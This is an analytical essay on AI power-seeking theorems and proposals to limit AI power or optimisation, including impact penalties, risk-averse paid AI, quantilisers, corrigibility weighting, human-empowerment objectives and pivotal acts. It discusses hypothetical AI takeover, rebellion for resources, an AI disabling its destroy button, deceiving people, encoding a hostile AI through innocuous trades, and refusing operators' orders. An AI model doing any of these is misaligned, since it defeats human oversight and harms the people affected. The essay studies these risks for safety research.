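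Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Far fewer people would try to rule the world than would rob a bank. Anyone who predicts an AI takeover has to show that the AI would care so little about the consequences for people that it would accept their complete disempowerment to gain more power.

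Thorstad objects that the theorems mostly concern shutdown. An AI that resists shutdown would be hard to stop if it were already trying to disempower humanity, but this doesn't show that it would try. Power in Turner's sense also doesn't have to threaten anyone, since an agent could seek it to save the whales or drink green tea. The agent might keep more options open by leaving people in charge of their own affairs, because a world without them would have fewer agents to interact with.

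Thorstad also thinks the counting argument proves too much. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. In the fork example, replacing the one cell on the left with ten would reduce the share of reward functions that favour the right from 3/4 to 3/13.

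If this would work, designers could make AI systems safe by building a Dreamland for them. If it wouldn't, because an intelligent agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states is a bad way to predict what agents do. This is a strong objection to using the theorems as forecasts. The natural reply is that a goal could be about far more differences in the outside world than in a room of counted sheep. That seems true, but it assumes something about which goals AI systems are likely to have, and the theorems were meant to work without such an assumption.

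Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about a particular agent by rearranging its goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a different set of values, but not one he could easily have ended up with. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, many more rearrangements would favour crime, but he would be no more likely to become a criminal. Likewise, an AI trained on a great deal of human writing may be very unlikely to acquire most of the goals in the count. Retargetability answers this objection only a little, because it counts training settings instead of goals, and although developers do choose those settings, they don't choose them at random.

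Thorstad tried to show that capable systems may understand more than their literal instructions by asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. GPT-4o rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence, since a sensible answer to a hypothetical question doesn't show how an agent would act if such a plan raised its score.

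All three objections concern the first half of Turner's conjecture, that unaligned goals tend to lead to catastrophe. If Thorstad is right, a penalty on power is less necessary than Turner thinks, but that would not make it less effective.

### Tarsney's qualified defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. He agrees that the existing theorems depend on special assumptions about goals and environments, but thinks they contain a truth that can be stated more generally. His agents face a decision tree of choices and chance events and maximise expected utility over the final outcomes. At each point, every strategy available to an agent would produce some probability distribution over outcomes, called a lottery. Roughly, the wider the set of available lotteries, the more power the agent has.

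Tarsney then imagines an agent with randomly generated goals. He assumes that the process generating them treats all outcomes alike, rules out no set of goals in advance, and gives the agent at least some preference between outcomes. Such an agent's choice between two situations depends on how their sets of lotteries compare.

| What the more powerful situation offers | How a random agent chooses |
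|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | More likely than not to take it |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to go further in every direction | Almost certain to take it |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | At least as likely as not to take it |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, with room to go further in every direction | More likely than not to take it |

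These results cover some familiar cases. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed, so survival gives it at least as many lotteries to choose from. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can ignore it. Money and computing power may widen the options in every direction, in which case an agent would accept at least a small risk to get them.

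Most real choices, however, close off some options and open up others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A veto lets an agent rule out one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. A boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes prefers the veto, which guarantees a good outcome, over the boost, which gives an 11/12 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9.

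This is awkward for AUP, because a penalty has to assign a number to every plan, and someone has to decide which goals to average over. If they draw utilities uniformly and independently, the boost is worth about 0.57 on average and the veto about 0.55, so the boost counts as the larger gain. But an agent that is easy to please would gain more from the veto. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their measure also depends on the distribution of goals. If every goal in the distribution is to be shut down, then shutdown has the most power.

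The difficulty largely disappears at the extreme. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no situation is better for any goal. Tarsney shows that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Most goals would therefore favour a takeover attempt by an AI with a good chance of success, unless the attempt had serious downsides or the AI's prospects were already good. The argument predicts much less if AI systems remain among many competitors, none with a realistic chance of dominating. This is encouraging for Turner's purposes, because a takeover is the gain in power that matters most and the one on which different measures are most likely to agree.

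Tarsney answers Thorstad only in part. He supports the claim that power is useful for most goals, and he shows that, under his assumptions, agents with random goals would often choose it. He doesn't argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, but he points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

Tarsney also leaves open whether one agent's gain is another's loss. If friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking for it, each has absolute power over the pizza in his sense. Power becomes competitive when agents want different things and won't give way. This is probably the usual case between people and an unaligned AI, but neither Tarsney's results nor Turner's establish it.

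### What the penalty needs to be true

Even if Turner is right that most goals reward seeking power over people, it doesn't follow that an AI that gains no power will cause no catastrophe. People lost in a desert usually die of thirst, but someone with plenty of water can still die of the heat. Turner has said he means the conjecture in the stronger sense that if an optimal policy is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason, leaving aside goals that value harm for its own sake. None of the theorems proves this, because they compare how many goals favour one branch over another, and catastrophe doesn't appear in them.

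Even the stronger version describes what an AI would do without the penalty. With the penalty, a different plan may be optimal, and the AI will choose the best plan that gains it little power. Suppose an AI has to destroy a stock of dangerous chips, and the easiest method also destroys the chips that run the world's water supply. The AI has no wish to rule anyone, and its own power might fall. A penalty on gains would not apply to the damage. A penalty that also covered losses might apply, since many goals are harder to achieve without clean water, but only if they became harder for the AI itself.

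Turner imagines an event that leaves human beings too traumatised to achieve much of anything and affects nobody else. He points out that people lose power in this case. But the AI's power may be unchanged, so a penalty based only on the AI's power may not register the event at all. The AI can calculate this penalty without a model of human beings, so the penalty can miss harms that fall only on them.

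Turner replies that an AI has little reason to harm people unless doing so helps it reach its goal. This is plausible for deliberate takeovers, which he mainly wants to prevent. It is less convincing for damage that an AI causes because avoiding it would take effort, and it doesn't cover a gradual loss of control to many systems that each gain very little power. The argument also assumes that the AI starts out weak enough for people to switch it off. The operators of a pivotal act might have to give their AI dangerous abilities before it begins, and a penalty on further gains wouldn't remove them. If they gave it too little power at the start, the penalty would hinder the act. Turner concedes that an AI that had to secure the future on its own would need power to do it.

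## The case for limiting what the agent wants or how hard it optimises

Other researchers have looked for limits that don't depend on how much the AI changes or gains. The AI might care very little about having vast resources, or choose among ordinary plans instead of searching for the best one. It might also put obedience ahead of its task, or aim to empower people.

### Making takeover a poor bargain

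In *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that companies should train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. They consider an AI with the wrong goal, such as making paperclips. If people would shut it down as soon as it started making them, it has little to lose by rebelling. They suggest paying the AI for its work and letting it spend the money as it likes, subject to safety checks, so that it would lose its future wages if a rebellion failed.

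Whether people could offer the AI enough to keep it loyal depends on its attitude to risk. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the whole universe and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. It also thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will give it what they promise. If it is risk-neutral, so that twice the resources are worth twice as much to it, rebelling is worth half the universe. People would have to offer it more than 0.5/0.51, or about 98%, of the universe.

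A risk-averse AI of the kind they recommend values a wealth of w dollars at

v(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where α sets how risk-averse it is. With α = 0.01, $100 is worth 0.63, $500 is worth 0.99 and the whole universe is worth 1. The rebellion is therefore worth 0.5, and an offer of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). The offer is worth more than the rebellion once x is above 100 × ln 51, which is about 393, so $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, that comes to a wage of about ten cents a day.

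Such an AI mostly compares probabilities. Some affordable offer will usually win it over if it thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover, but no offer will if it thinks payment is less likely. A rival couldn't outbid the $394 by promising the AI the universe if the AI thought there was a 50% chance of getting it.

Training doesn't have to hit an exact value of α. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the necessary payment would be $3.94 million, which could still be a fair price for a superintelligent worker. A much larger α would cause trouble, because the AI would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of $394. With this formula, the AI's choices also don't depend on how much it already owns, so it wouldn't take bigger risks as it grew richer.

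Critics object that some of the most valuable jobs, such as solving the alignment problem or coordinating a slowdown in AI development, need an agent that will take risks to gain resources. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI would be risk-averse only about its own resources. Similarly, hedge fund traders are mostly risk-averse about their own money, but their employers design salaries and bonuses to make them take more risks with the fund's money.

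For example, an AI might have to choose between a research project that is certain to make 40 units of progress and one that has a 50% chance of making 100 units and otherwise makes none. If the operators pay a dollar per unit, the AI picks the safe project because it values the pay from that project at 0.33 and the pay from the risky one at 0.32. The operators could instead hold a draw for a fixed prize of $500 and give the AI a 1% chance of winning for each unit of progress. The AI would then pick the risky project, which gives it a 50% chance of the prize, over the safe one, which gives it a 40% chance.

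This is a good reply if the operators can measure progress. With alignment research they often can't, at least at first, so Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying later, once people can judge the work. In their example, a promise of $633 in five years is equivalent to $394 now. The reply also requires the AI to keep its wages separate from the resources it manages for the task. An AI running a slowdown might control enormous computing clusters, and if it thought of them as its own, it would be very reluctant to give them back.

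The proposal limits how much the AI values a takeover, but not what it may do for pay. A risk-averse AI would therefore carry out a pivotal act if paid enough. But an AI that can stop every other AI project may also be almost certain that it could take over, and then the deal fails. If it puts its chances of takeover at 99% and its chances of being paid at 95%, it will rebel whatever the offer. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, and mainly hope to buy safety research and confessions of misalignment from earlier systems that are less sure they could take over. Critics worry that those systems would take the money and wait until they could rebel safely.

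A risk-averse AI might also refuse to carry out a pivotal act. Thornley and MacAskill imagine one that cares about human welfare and receives an order that would almost certainly help people greatly but would slightly raise the chance of a hellish future. It might refuse even if its operators thought the risk well worth taking. Paying the AI helps if it could use the money to make a catastrophe a little less bad. With a 90% chance of receiving and spending its pay in a catastrophe, it would accept an order that multiplied the risk by up to about 10. For an order that multiplied the risk by 1,000, it would need a 99.9% chance. A pivotal act could easily multiply the risk that much, because it is so unlike anything people normally do that some of the disasters it might cause are otherwise very unlikely. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies to combine risk aversion with following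 instructions rather than with maximising welfare.

All of this assumes that an AI trained on small gambles would treat a chance to rule the world the same way, and researchers have only begun to test that assumption.

### Choosing from ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed limiting how hard an AI optimises without changing its goal. The AI, which Taylor called a quantiliser, starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability p(a) of each action or plan a. This distribution could, for example, reflect how likely a person would be to choose each plan. The quantiliser ranks the plans by u and picks one at random from the best fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%.

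Very strange plans are rare in the base distribution, so a quantiliser seldom picks them even if they score well. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI told to cure cancer. It could lower cancer rates by making some other fatal illness more common. This plan might score highly under a badly written u, but people would hardly ever propose it. Similarly, an agent that only aims for a good enough score might build a subagent that maximises u without restraint, but a quantiliser probably wouldn't if people rarely do.

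Taylor also proved a limit on the harm. Let c(a) be the cost of plan a that u leaves out. Nobody needs to know what c is, as long as it is never negative. The quantiliser picks each plan in the top fraction with probability p(a)/q and never picks the others (apart from a small adjustment for ties), so

expected cost = (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a), summed over the top fraction

Adding the remaining plans to the sum cannot make it smaller. The sum over all plans, Σ p(a)c(a), is the expected cost of drawing a plan from the base distribution. The quantiliser's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that amount, which is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01.

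No other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected u. If a method gave some plan a probability above p(a)/q, and all the hidden harm came from that plan, the method would break the guarantee. A method that keeps the guarantee therefore does best by giving the plans with the highest u exactly p(a)/q each, which is what a quantiliser does.

This guarantee is strong when ordinary plans are good enough, but much weaker for a pivotal act, because hardly any ordinary plan would achieve one. Suppose one plan in a billion from the base distribution would stop all the dangerous AI projects, and one in a million would cause a catastrophe. Some plans might do both, since an AI that took over the world would also stop the other projects. If the successful plans rank highest, the results are as follows.

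| q | Chance of stopping the projects | Guaranteed limit on the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 in 1,000 | none |
| 0.000000001 | certain | none |

Lowering q raises the chance of success and the upper limit on the chance of catastrophe by the same factor. The guarantee can therefore ensure that success is more likely than catastrophe only if catastrophes are rarer than pivotal acts among ordinary plans. To be sure of success and guarantee a risk below 1%, fewer than one plan in 100 billion in the base distribution could be catastrophic. The true risk may be far below the guaranteed limit if most catastrophic plans score badly on u, but a takeover would score very well if u measures success at stopping other AI projects.

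The operators could choose a better base distribution, such as the plans that experts would write if asked to stop the projects. One in a thousand of those might work, and q = 0.001 would then be enough. But experts attempting something so drastic would probably also write more catastrophic plans. Ryan Carey's reason for trusting the base distribution, in *When to use quantilization* (2019), is that people may forget to mention some possible failures when they write a reward function, but they shouldn't forget the mistakes they often make themselves. This is sensible for stock trading or cooking, but nobody has attempted enough pivotal acts to know what the common mistakes are.

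Long tasks add a further problem if the AI quantilises each decision separately. With q = 0.5, after twenty decisions some sequences become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as in the base distribution. Taylor imagined a trading AI that buys or sells one share every minute while another computer records each choice as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million minutes, runs the record as a program. Each trade looks ordinary, but together they could encode a hostile AI. Quantilising the whole plan at once avoids this, but the AI must then decide everything in advance, which is hard if it has to keep melting GPUs for years.

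MIRI also notes that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. These benefits and harms may roughly cancel out in the base distribution, but a quantiliser could keep most of the harm and lose the benefit. Taylor left open whether an organisation could use a quantiliser to shut down rogue AI projects. *Quantilization*, an entry on the LessWrong forum, describes quantilisation as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

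### Putting the task last

Nayebi penalises impact, but relies mainly on the order of the agent's five objectives. In the basic version, an assistant and a person play one round of a game. The assistant can act at once, which disables its off switch; propose the action and wait for approval; or shut itself down. It also sends the person a message. Its score is k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + k₃U₃ + k₄U₄ + k₅U₅, where the weights decrease from k₁ to k₅.

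| Objective | Score |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting at once or shutting down |
| U₂, switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, otherwise negative |
| U₃, truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 |
| U₄, low impact | 0 if expected auxiliary rewards stay the same, down to −1 as they change |
| U₅, task | between −M and M |

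Let d be the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero. Nayebi's first theorem requires three gaps between the weights:

k₁ > k₃ + ½k₄ + Mk₅

k₃ > ½k₄ + Mk₅

k₄ > (2M/d)k₅

Under these conditions, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and has an impact penalty of zero. The assistant tries to do well at the task only once these requirements are met. The proof shows that if a policy breaks one of these requirements, replacing the offending choice with a compliant one raises the score, even if the task then goes as badly as possible.

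For example, let M = 1, d = 0.01 and k₅ = 1. Weights of 304, 203, 202 and 201 for the first four objectives satisfy the conditions. The smallest possible impact then lowers the assistant's score by 0.01 × 201 = 2.01 points. The best possible result on the task scores only 2 points more than the worst, so no success at the task can outweigh even the smallest impact.

This design is unsuitable for a pivotal act. The proof assumes that the assistant always has an option with no impact penalty. In the version with many rounds, the assistant chooses which action to propose, and it can propose doing nothing. If every useful plan has some impact, it will get its best score by proposing to do nothing and waiting for approval, so it would be honest and obedient but never propose a pivotal act. The deference objective doesn't prevent this, because it rewards the assistant for waiting, whatever it has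 proposed.

Designers could reduce k₄ until the reward for the task sometimes outweighs the penalty, but they would lose the theorem's guarantee of low impact. They could also choose auxiliary rewards that the act wouldn't affect. If none of these rewards depends on GPUs, melting every GPU might incur no penalty, but many other disasters might also go unpenalised.

The guarantee also depends on how accurately the system learns the five objectives, and real systems would learn them imperfectly. Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation is at most a constant times ε, where ε combines errors in the learned objectives with errors in planning. Larger gaps between the weights make the constant smaller. But the limit on learning errors has to hold in every possible situation, including a pivotal act, where nobody could have tested the system.

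When the agent acts over many rounds, the gaps must also outweigh everything a choice could change later. Larger weights can't achieve this if the discount factor γ is 1/2 or more. At γ = 1/2, a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one, so the agent would be far too impatient for a long project. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards. Any subagents must also have the same five objectives.

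Even a perfectly corrigible assistant can do harm. In Nayebi's example, the task has a value of −2, shutting down has a value of −1, and the operator approves everything, so the assistant follows all the rules and produces the worse result. To prove that people benefit on balance, Nayebi assumes that the operator refuses whenever the action looks worse than shutdown. That assumption is hard to meet when the operator is judging a plan to change the world's future.

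### Making human power the goal

Turner's penalty covers only the AI's own power. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose measuring people's power directly and having the AI increase it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive most of a revised version from axioms.

Their AI doesn't try to learn what people actually want. It considers a wide range of goals that a person might have and estimates how likely the person would be to achieve each one, allowing for human mistakes and for what everyone else will do. In the revised version, goals that take longer to reach count for less. The person's power, in bits, is

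P = log₂ Σ (chance of achieving goal g)², summed over all goals g

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Squaring each outcome's probability makes reliable control count as more power than a gamble.

To stop the AI from giving all the power to a few people, Heitzig and Potham combine each person's power P, measured in bits, into a total of −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξP), where the sum is over everyone and ξ sets how strongly the AI avoids inequality. With ξ = 1 and two people who have one bit each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them loses that bit, their term rises to 1 and the sum is above 1 however much power the other gains, so the total falls. To protect one person's last bit against gains by eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33.

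The AI then assesses long-term human power, giving extra weight to avoiding periods or possible futures in which people have very little. It maximises this only softly. If one action leads to one more bit of long-term power than another, the AI is 2^β times as likely to choose it, where β sets how hard the AI optimises. Heitzig and Potham want β to be finite because their measure will almost certainly miss something important about power, and an AI that fully maximised the measure might sacrifice whatever the measure missed.

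They tested the 2025 version in a small grid world where a locked door separated a person from part of the grid. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. Their calculations for other simple cases are also encouraging. They show that the AI would make binding promises so that people could plan around them. If a person made mistakes 10% of the time, it would ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order.

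But Heitzig and Potham also find incentives that most people would not want in a powerful AI. In one case, the AI has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. A person has more power with the AI's help, and destroying the AI would end that help permanently. For most settings, the AI disables the destroy button. It usually leaves the pause button working, but may disable that too if its help is very valuable or it expects people to press the buttons often.

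The AI might also gain more power than the people it is helping. Even if it shared all its research, some results might be useful only to the AI because nobody else could understand them. It might also deceive people about each other. If people would cooperate only when they wrongly believed that others would, the AI could increase everyone's power by encouraging that belief.

Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that these effects are bad, since they occur only when they increase human power as the AI measures it. This is a weak defence of an AI disabling its destroy button. People would most need that button if the AI had overestimated how much it was helping them, and an AI that had made this mistake would have an especially strong incentive to disable it. Heitzig and Potham do warn that the AI's model of the world could encourage wishful thinking, and they call for independent attempts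 to break the whole approach.

This objective doesn't limit how much the AI may change the world. If the AI expected a hostile system to disempower everyone, a pivotal act that stopped that system would score very well because it would preserve an enormous amount of human power. The AI might still not choose the act if it had many alternatives. With β = 5, an action that is one bit better than each of a million alternatives is 32 times as likely as any one of them, but the AI would pick it only about three times in 100,000. A larger β would make the act more likely but would also make errors in the measure more dangerous.

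If the AI did choose a pivotal act, it might do so without an order, which would make it closer to what Bostrom calls a sovereign than to a genie. Heitzig and Potham also mention letting the AI pursue some other goal as long as long-term human power doesn't fall below its starting level, though they note that this condition may be impossible to meet. It seems better suited to a pivotal act than a limit on the AI's own power would be, because it would permit very large changes and still count the loss of a city's water supply as a harm. But the AI would have to predict how billions of people would behave, and the AI in Yudkowsky's main example of a pivotal act couldn't model human minds in any detail.

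## The case against relying on impact limits or single decisive acts

All these designs require people to decide in advance what the AI should limit, whether that is physical change, its own power or how hard it optimises. Paul Christiano thought an AI should learn from people which changes to avoid.

### Learning what people would object to

In a comment under Yudkowsky's *Low impact*, Christiano describes an agent that predicts whether a person would call a possible change problematic if asked, and avoids making the change if the answer is probably yes. An agent that is bad at these predictions will be unsure about many changes, but Christiano thinks it could still behave well if it handled that uncertainty properly.

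This agent can use the size of a change as evidence of its importance. Suppose it can learn what a big change is, but not the more complicated idea of an important change. If 1% of big changes are important, it can at least give every big change a 1% chance of being important. Christiano concludes that an agent able to learn what a big change is could act at least as safely as one that had learned an impact measure first.

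Suppose, for illustration, that an objectionable change would do harm equal to a thousand times the task's value. If the agent thinks a big change has a 1% chance of being objectionable, the expected harm is ten times the task's value, so the agent won't make the change. If the operators say they want this particular change, the agent might lower its estimate to one in 100,000. The expected harm is then a hundredth of the task's value, and the agent goes ahead. With an impact penalty, the operators would need a separate rule to exempt the change.

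Christiano also argued on practical grounds that machine learning had a better record than attempts to work concepts out by hand, and that it fitted existing systems. In a similar comment on Arbital, he suggested that AI systems should learn even probabilistic reasoning for themselves. He didn't expect low impact to have a clean definition, given the difficulties Yudkowsky had listed.

Yudkowsky replied that he would worry much less if there were an easily trained concept that covered everything an AI shouldn't do, left room for pivotal acts and held up under strong optimisation. He expected the first powerful systems to be limited, with designers who would not want to make them intelligent enough to learn whatever they needed. Such an AI might be unable to tell harmless changes from disastrous ones, and would flag far too many changes. If a plan to melt the world's GPUs had 10,000 big effects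 and people would object to 1% of them, the ten checkers in his example would need more than three weeks to go through the list.

He also thought that a learned model of people's objections could fail as the AI gained more options, just as the right pattern of static can fool an image classifier. An AI that searches for plans with no predicted objections would tend to find the cases where the model fails.

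Christiano was considering the same change, from a weak agent with dumb plans to a smarter one whose plans might succeed partly by looking low-impact. He asked whether Yudkowsky feared that an agent could learn a good measure of impact but rely on some other rule that worked better in simple settings and failed later. This is a gap in Christiano's argument, because he shows that a learner could do as well as an agent with a separate impact measure, but not that training would produce such a learner.

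Christiano thought that experiments could settle how hard these things are to learn. Yudkowsky doubted they would do so in time. If simple learners failed, Christiano could say better predictors would fix the problem, and if they succeeded, Yudkowsky could say the test cases were too similar to the training cases. The assumption that mattered might go untested until someone used the AI for the real task. Yudkowsky didn't object to trying both approaches in parallel.

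Christiano (2016) answered part of this in a discussion of how to get an AI to make a safe burrito. He wanted a judge, a process that people could actually run to decide whether something is a safe burrito. He had no hope for an AI that generalises the idea of a burrito from a few examples. If the judge examines only 1% of the burritos, it can use 50 times as many resources on each as the AI used to make it, and total resource use rises by only half. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the AI seized control of the ratings or used a poison that the judge's builders didn't know about. Christiano expected to find some way for the judge to overcome such tactics, but called this the biggest open problem for his approach.

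A pivotal act is a hard case for such a judge because people can't try out a plan to stop every AI project in the world, see whether they would have objected, and use the result to improve the judge, as they can with a plan to make a burrito.

Victoria Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that an impact measure may need information about human preferences, in which case it isn't necessarily easier to build than a system that learns human values in general. She wasn't very certain, but she thought keeping the impact measure separate might still help, because people could see which part of the reward function was there to keep impact low.

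### Losing control without a large step

Christiano also doubts that things will go wrong because an AI with a small job does something enormous. He expects people to want AI systems to have large effects, such as helping them design and enforce agreements on dangerous technology, negotiate with each other and improve their institutions.

In the bad outcome he considers most likely, AI makes the world change faster and faster, and people understand less and less of it. They have to rely on AI to get anything done, and so give up the ability to choose their direction. They might like to stop and think, but they don't trust everyone else to wait. This could end in a sudden disaster, though he thinks the world is more likely to drift off course over months or years. He asks in what sense these terrible outcomes would have a higher impact than the intended ones, and the question is hard to answer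 well.

Suppose a government uses AI to draft its budget, then to choose its contractors, and then to write the tests for the next AI it buys. Each system could stay well below an impact limit B, and none would have to gain much power. Ten years later, officials might still sign all the documents but be unable to explain any of them.

Measuring impact against a baseline of doing nothing can make this worse. Armstrong noticed that if two AIs share a task, and either would finish it alone if the other stopped, each can correctly calculate that its own work makes almost no difference. In a competitive market, most AI systems have a replacement like this. If one firm switches off its automated trading, a rival's software makes the same trades. Each system can therefore have a low measured impact even though together they transform the market.

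Christiano does describe a situation in which people would need low-impact AI. They could build an AI capable of transforming the world quickly, but they would all have decided not to, and their main remaining worry would be doing it by accident. He thinks it is coherent to plan for this situation, but that it is quite unlikely and has no precedent. Someone very pessimistic about other approaches could still consider it the best hope.

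Supporters of pivotal acts could reply that gradual loss of control also depends on ever more capable AI, so an act that stopped people from building it would stop the gradual loss of control as well. This is correct, but if no year looks much worse than the one before, it isn't clear when a careful group would decide to act, and by the time it did, it might depend on the same systems as everyone else.

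### Pressure to weaken the penalty

Oliver Habryka, who recommended a grant for Turner's work, thought impact measures were very unlikely to lead to much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment. Various other researchers had told him the same. He supported the grant because he liked how Turner worked, and because some people whose judgement he trusted were excited about the research. Without their enthusiasm, he would have worried that the research would draw attention away from better approaches and bring in dubious philosophical assumptions.

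Turner asked about the reasons for this pessimism and began by listing those he agreed with or found reasonable. Several concern competition. An impact penalty takes computing power and engineering time. It also slows training if developers start with a strict penalty and relax it gradually, and a developer afraid of losing a race will be tempted to relax it faster. As in the lake example, the system might behave well until the last cut in λ, giving a hurried operator no warning.

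Turner also considered a world where people know how to build powerful AI but not how to align it. Low-impact AI would be most useful there, but the first developer to relax the penalty too far or drop it "ends the game".

Suppose ten developers have such systems, and each has a 2% chance per year of making this mistake. The chance that all ten avoid it for ten years is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so low-impact AI looks like a bad permanent arrangement. A pivotal act needs much less time. If one group completes the act within a year, the chance that nobody has made the mistake by then is about 82%. But the race still pressures that group to choose λ quickly, for the most dangerous task anyone has ever given an AI.

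Some replies to Turner's question raise further problems. Wei Dai thought AUP might prevent only catastrophic side effects. An AI that was safe only because of AUP would then be unsuitable for ordinary goals such as inventing a better widget, and people would have to reserve it for reducing existential risk. That would be acceptable for a pivotal act, but it gives a company little commercial reason to develop the penalty. Abram Demski disliked giving people a slider between safety and capability and hoping they would leave it near the safe end. He also pointed out that a slightly wrong impact measure can make an AI less friendly than having no measure would. Rohin Shah expected that an AI with a safe, value-neutral impact measure would be unable to do much.

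### Pivotal processes

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch objects to planning pivotal acts at all. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he agrees that humanity may need a large change of course, but he does not think one person, institution or AI system should try to bring it about alone.

His main concern is how the plan affects everyone else before the group carries it out. If a laboratory intends to burn the world's GPUs, other laboratories will fear that it may destroy the world by mistake, and they will become more desperate to carry out their own pivotal acts first. The laboratory must also hire people who are willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. Its chief executive must then worry that one of them will leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company for a different idea of the greater good.

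Critch distinguishes a pivotal act from a pivotal outcome, which many institutions could reach through what he calls a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed and built the devices and installed them in their own territories. Although he doesn't predict that the process will succeed, Critch thinks it would be safer than the act because the world would change a piece at a time, and easier because nobody would seem to be planning to change everything alone.

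In the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and he thought Critch's plan sounded milder only because it was vague. This seems fair, because a network that can destroy any computer on Earth is frightening no matter how many institutions install it.

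Other commenters found technical problems. There would be far too much activity for people to monitor, so computers would have to do it. Detecting a rogue AI is difficult, so the software would be complicated and need frequent updates. One commenter argued that a superhuman hacker could probably break into any system like that. The hacker would only have to suppress the alarm until the AI had shielded some computers from the pulses. Another pointed out that the system would sometimes be wrong, and asked whether a network based in the United States would fire on a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia.

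None of this answers Critch's point that planning a pivotal act would cause fear. Critch accepts Yudkowsky's claim that no weak act would be enough, but sees it as a reason for nobody to act alone, while Yudkowsky sees it as a reason to be honest about how much force any solution needs.

A critic of the term "pivotal act" makes a related case by comparing AI with a nuclear power station. Commandos could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor, but most of a power station's safety comes from layers of protection that keep one failure from causing another. The critic expects the same of AI. A defender of the term replied that AI is too new for general lessons about complex systems to settle the matter. Another participant added that many plans sound somewhat helpful but don't end the danger, even when combined. Supporters of a pivotal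 process therefore have to show how its parts would together end the danger.

### MIRI's present position

MIRI no longer works mainly on making such an AI safe to build. According to MIRI (2025), its main focus until about 2022 was technical research meant to make smarter-than-human AI possible without catastrophe. It has since turned to warning people about the race to build such systems, and in 2023 it adopted the aim of getting the major governments to agree to halt progress towards them.

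In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of MIRI's Technical Governance Team describe what the halt could look like. They call preventing superintelligence until people have dealt with the catastrophic risks "the only acceptable solution". Yudkowsky also wants a treaty, and told the *New York Times* that he would consider his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a success if it helped bring about an effective one that shut AI down. He called any other result a "sad little consolation prize on the way to death", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*.

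The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later. It would limit AI training by the total number of arithmetic operations. Developers would need approval for any training run above 10²² operations, and runs above 10²⁴ would be banned. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that upper limit. Anyone who owned more than 16 top-end AI chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

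A cap on training isn't enough, because algorithms improve. If they became three times as efficient every year, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve after three years what 2.7 × 10²⁵ achieves today. The agreement therefore also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating easier.

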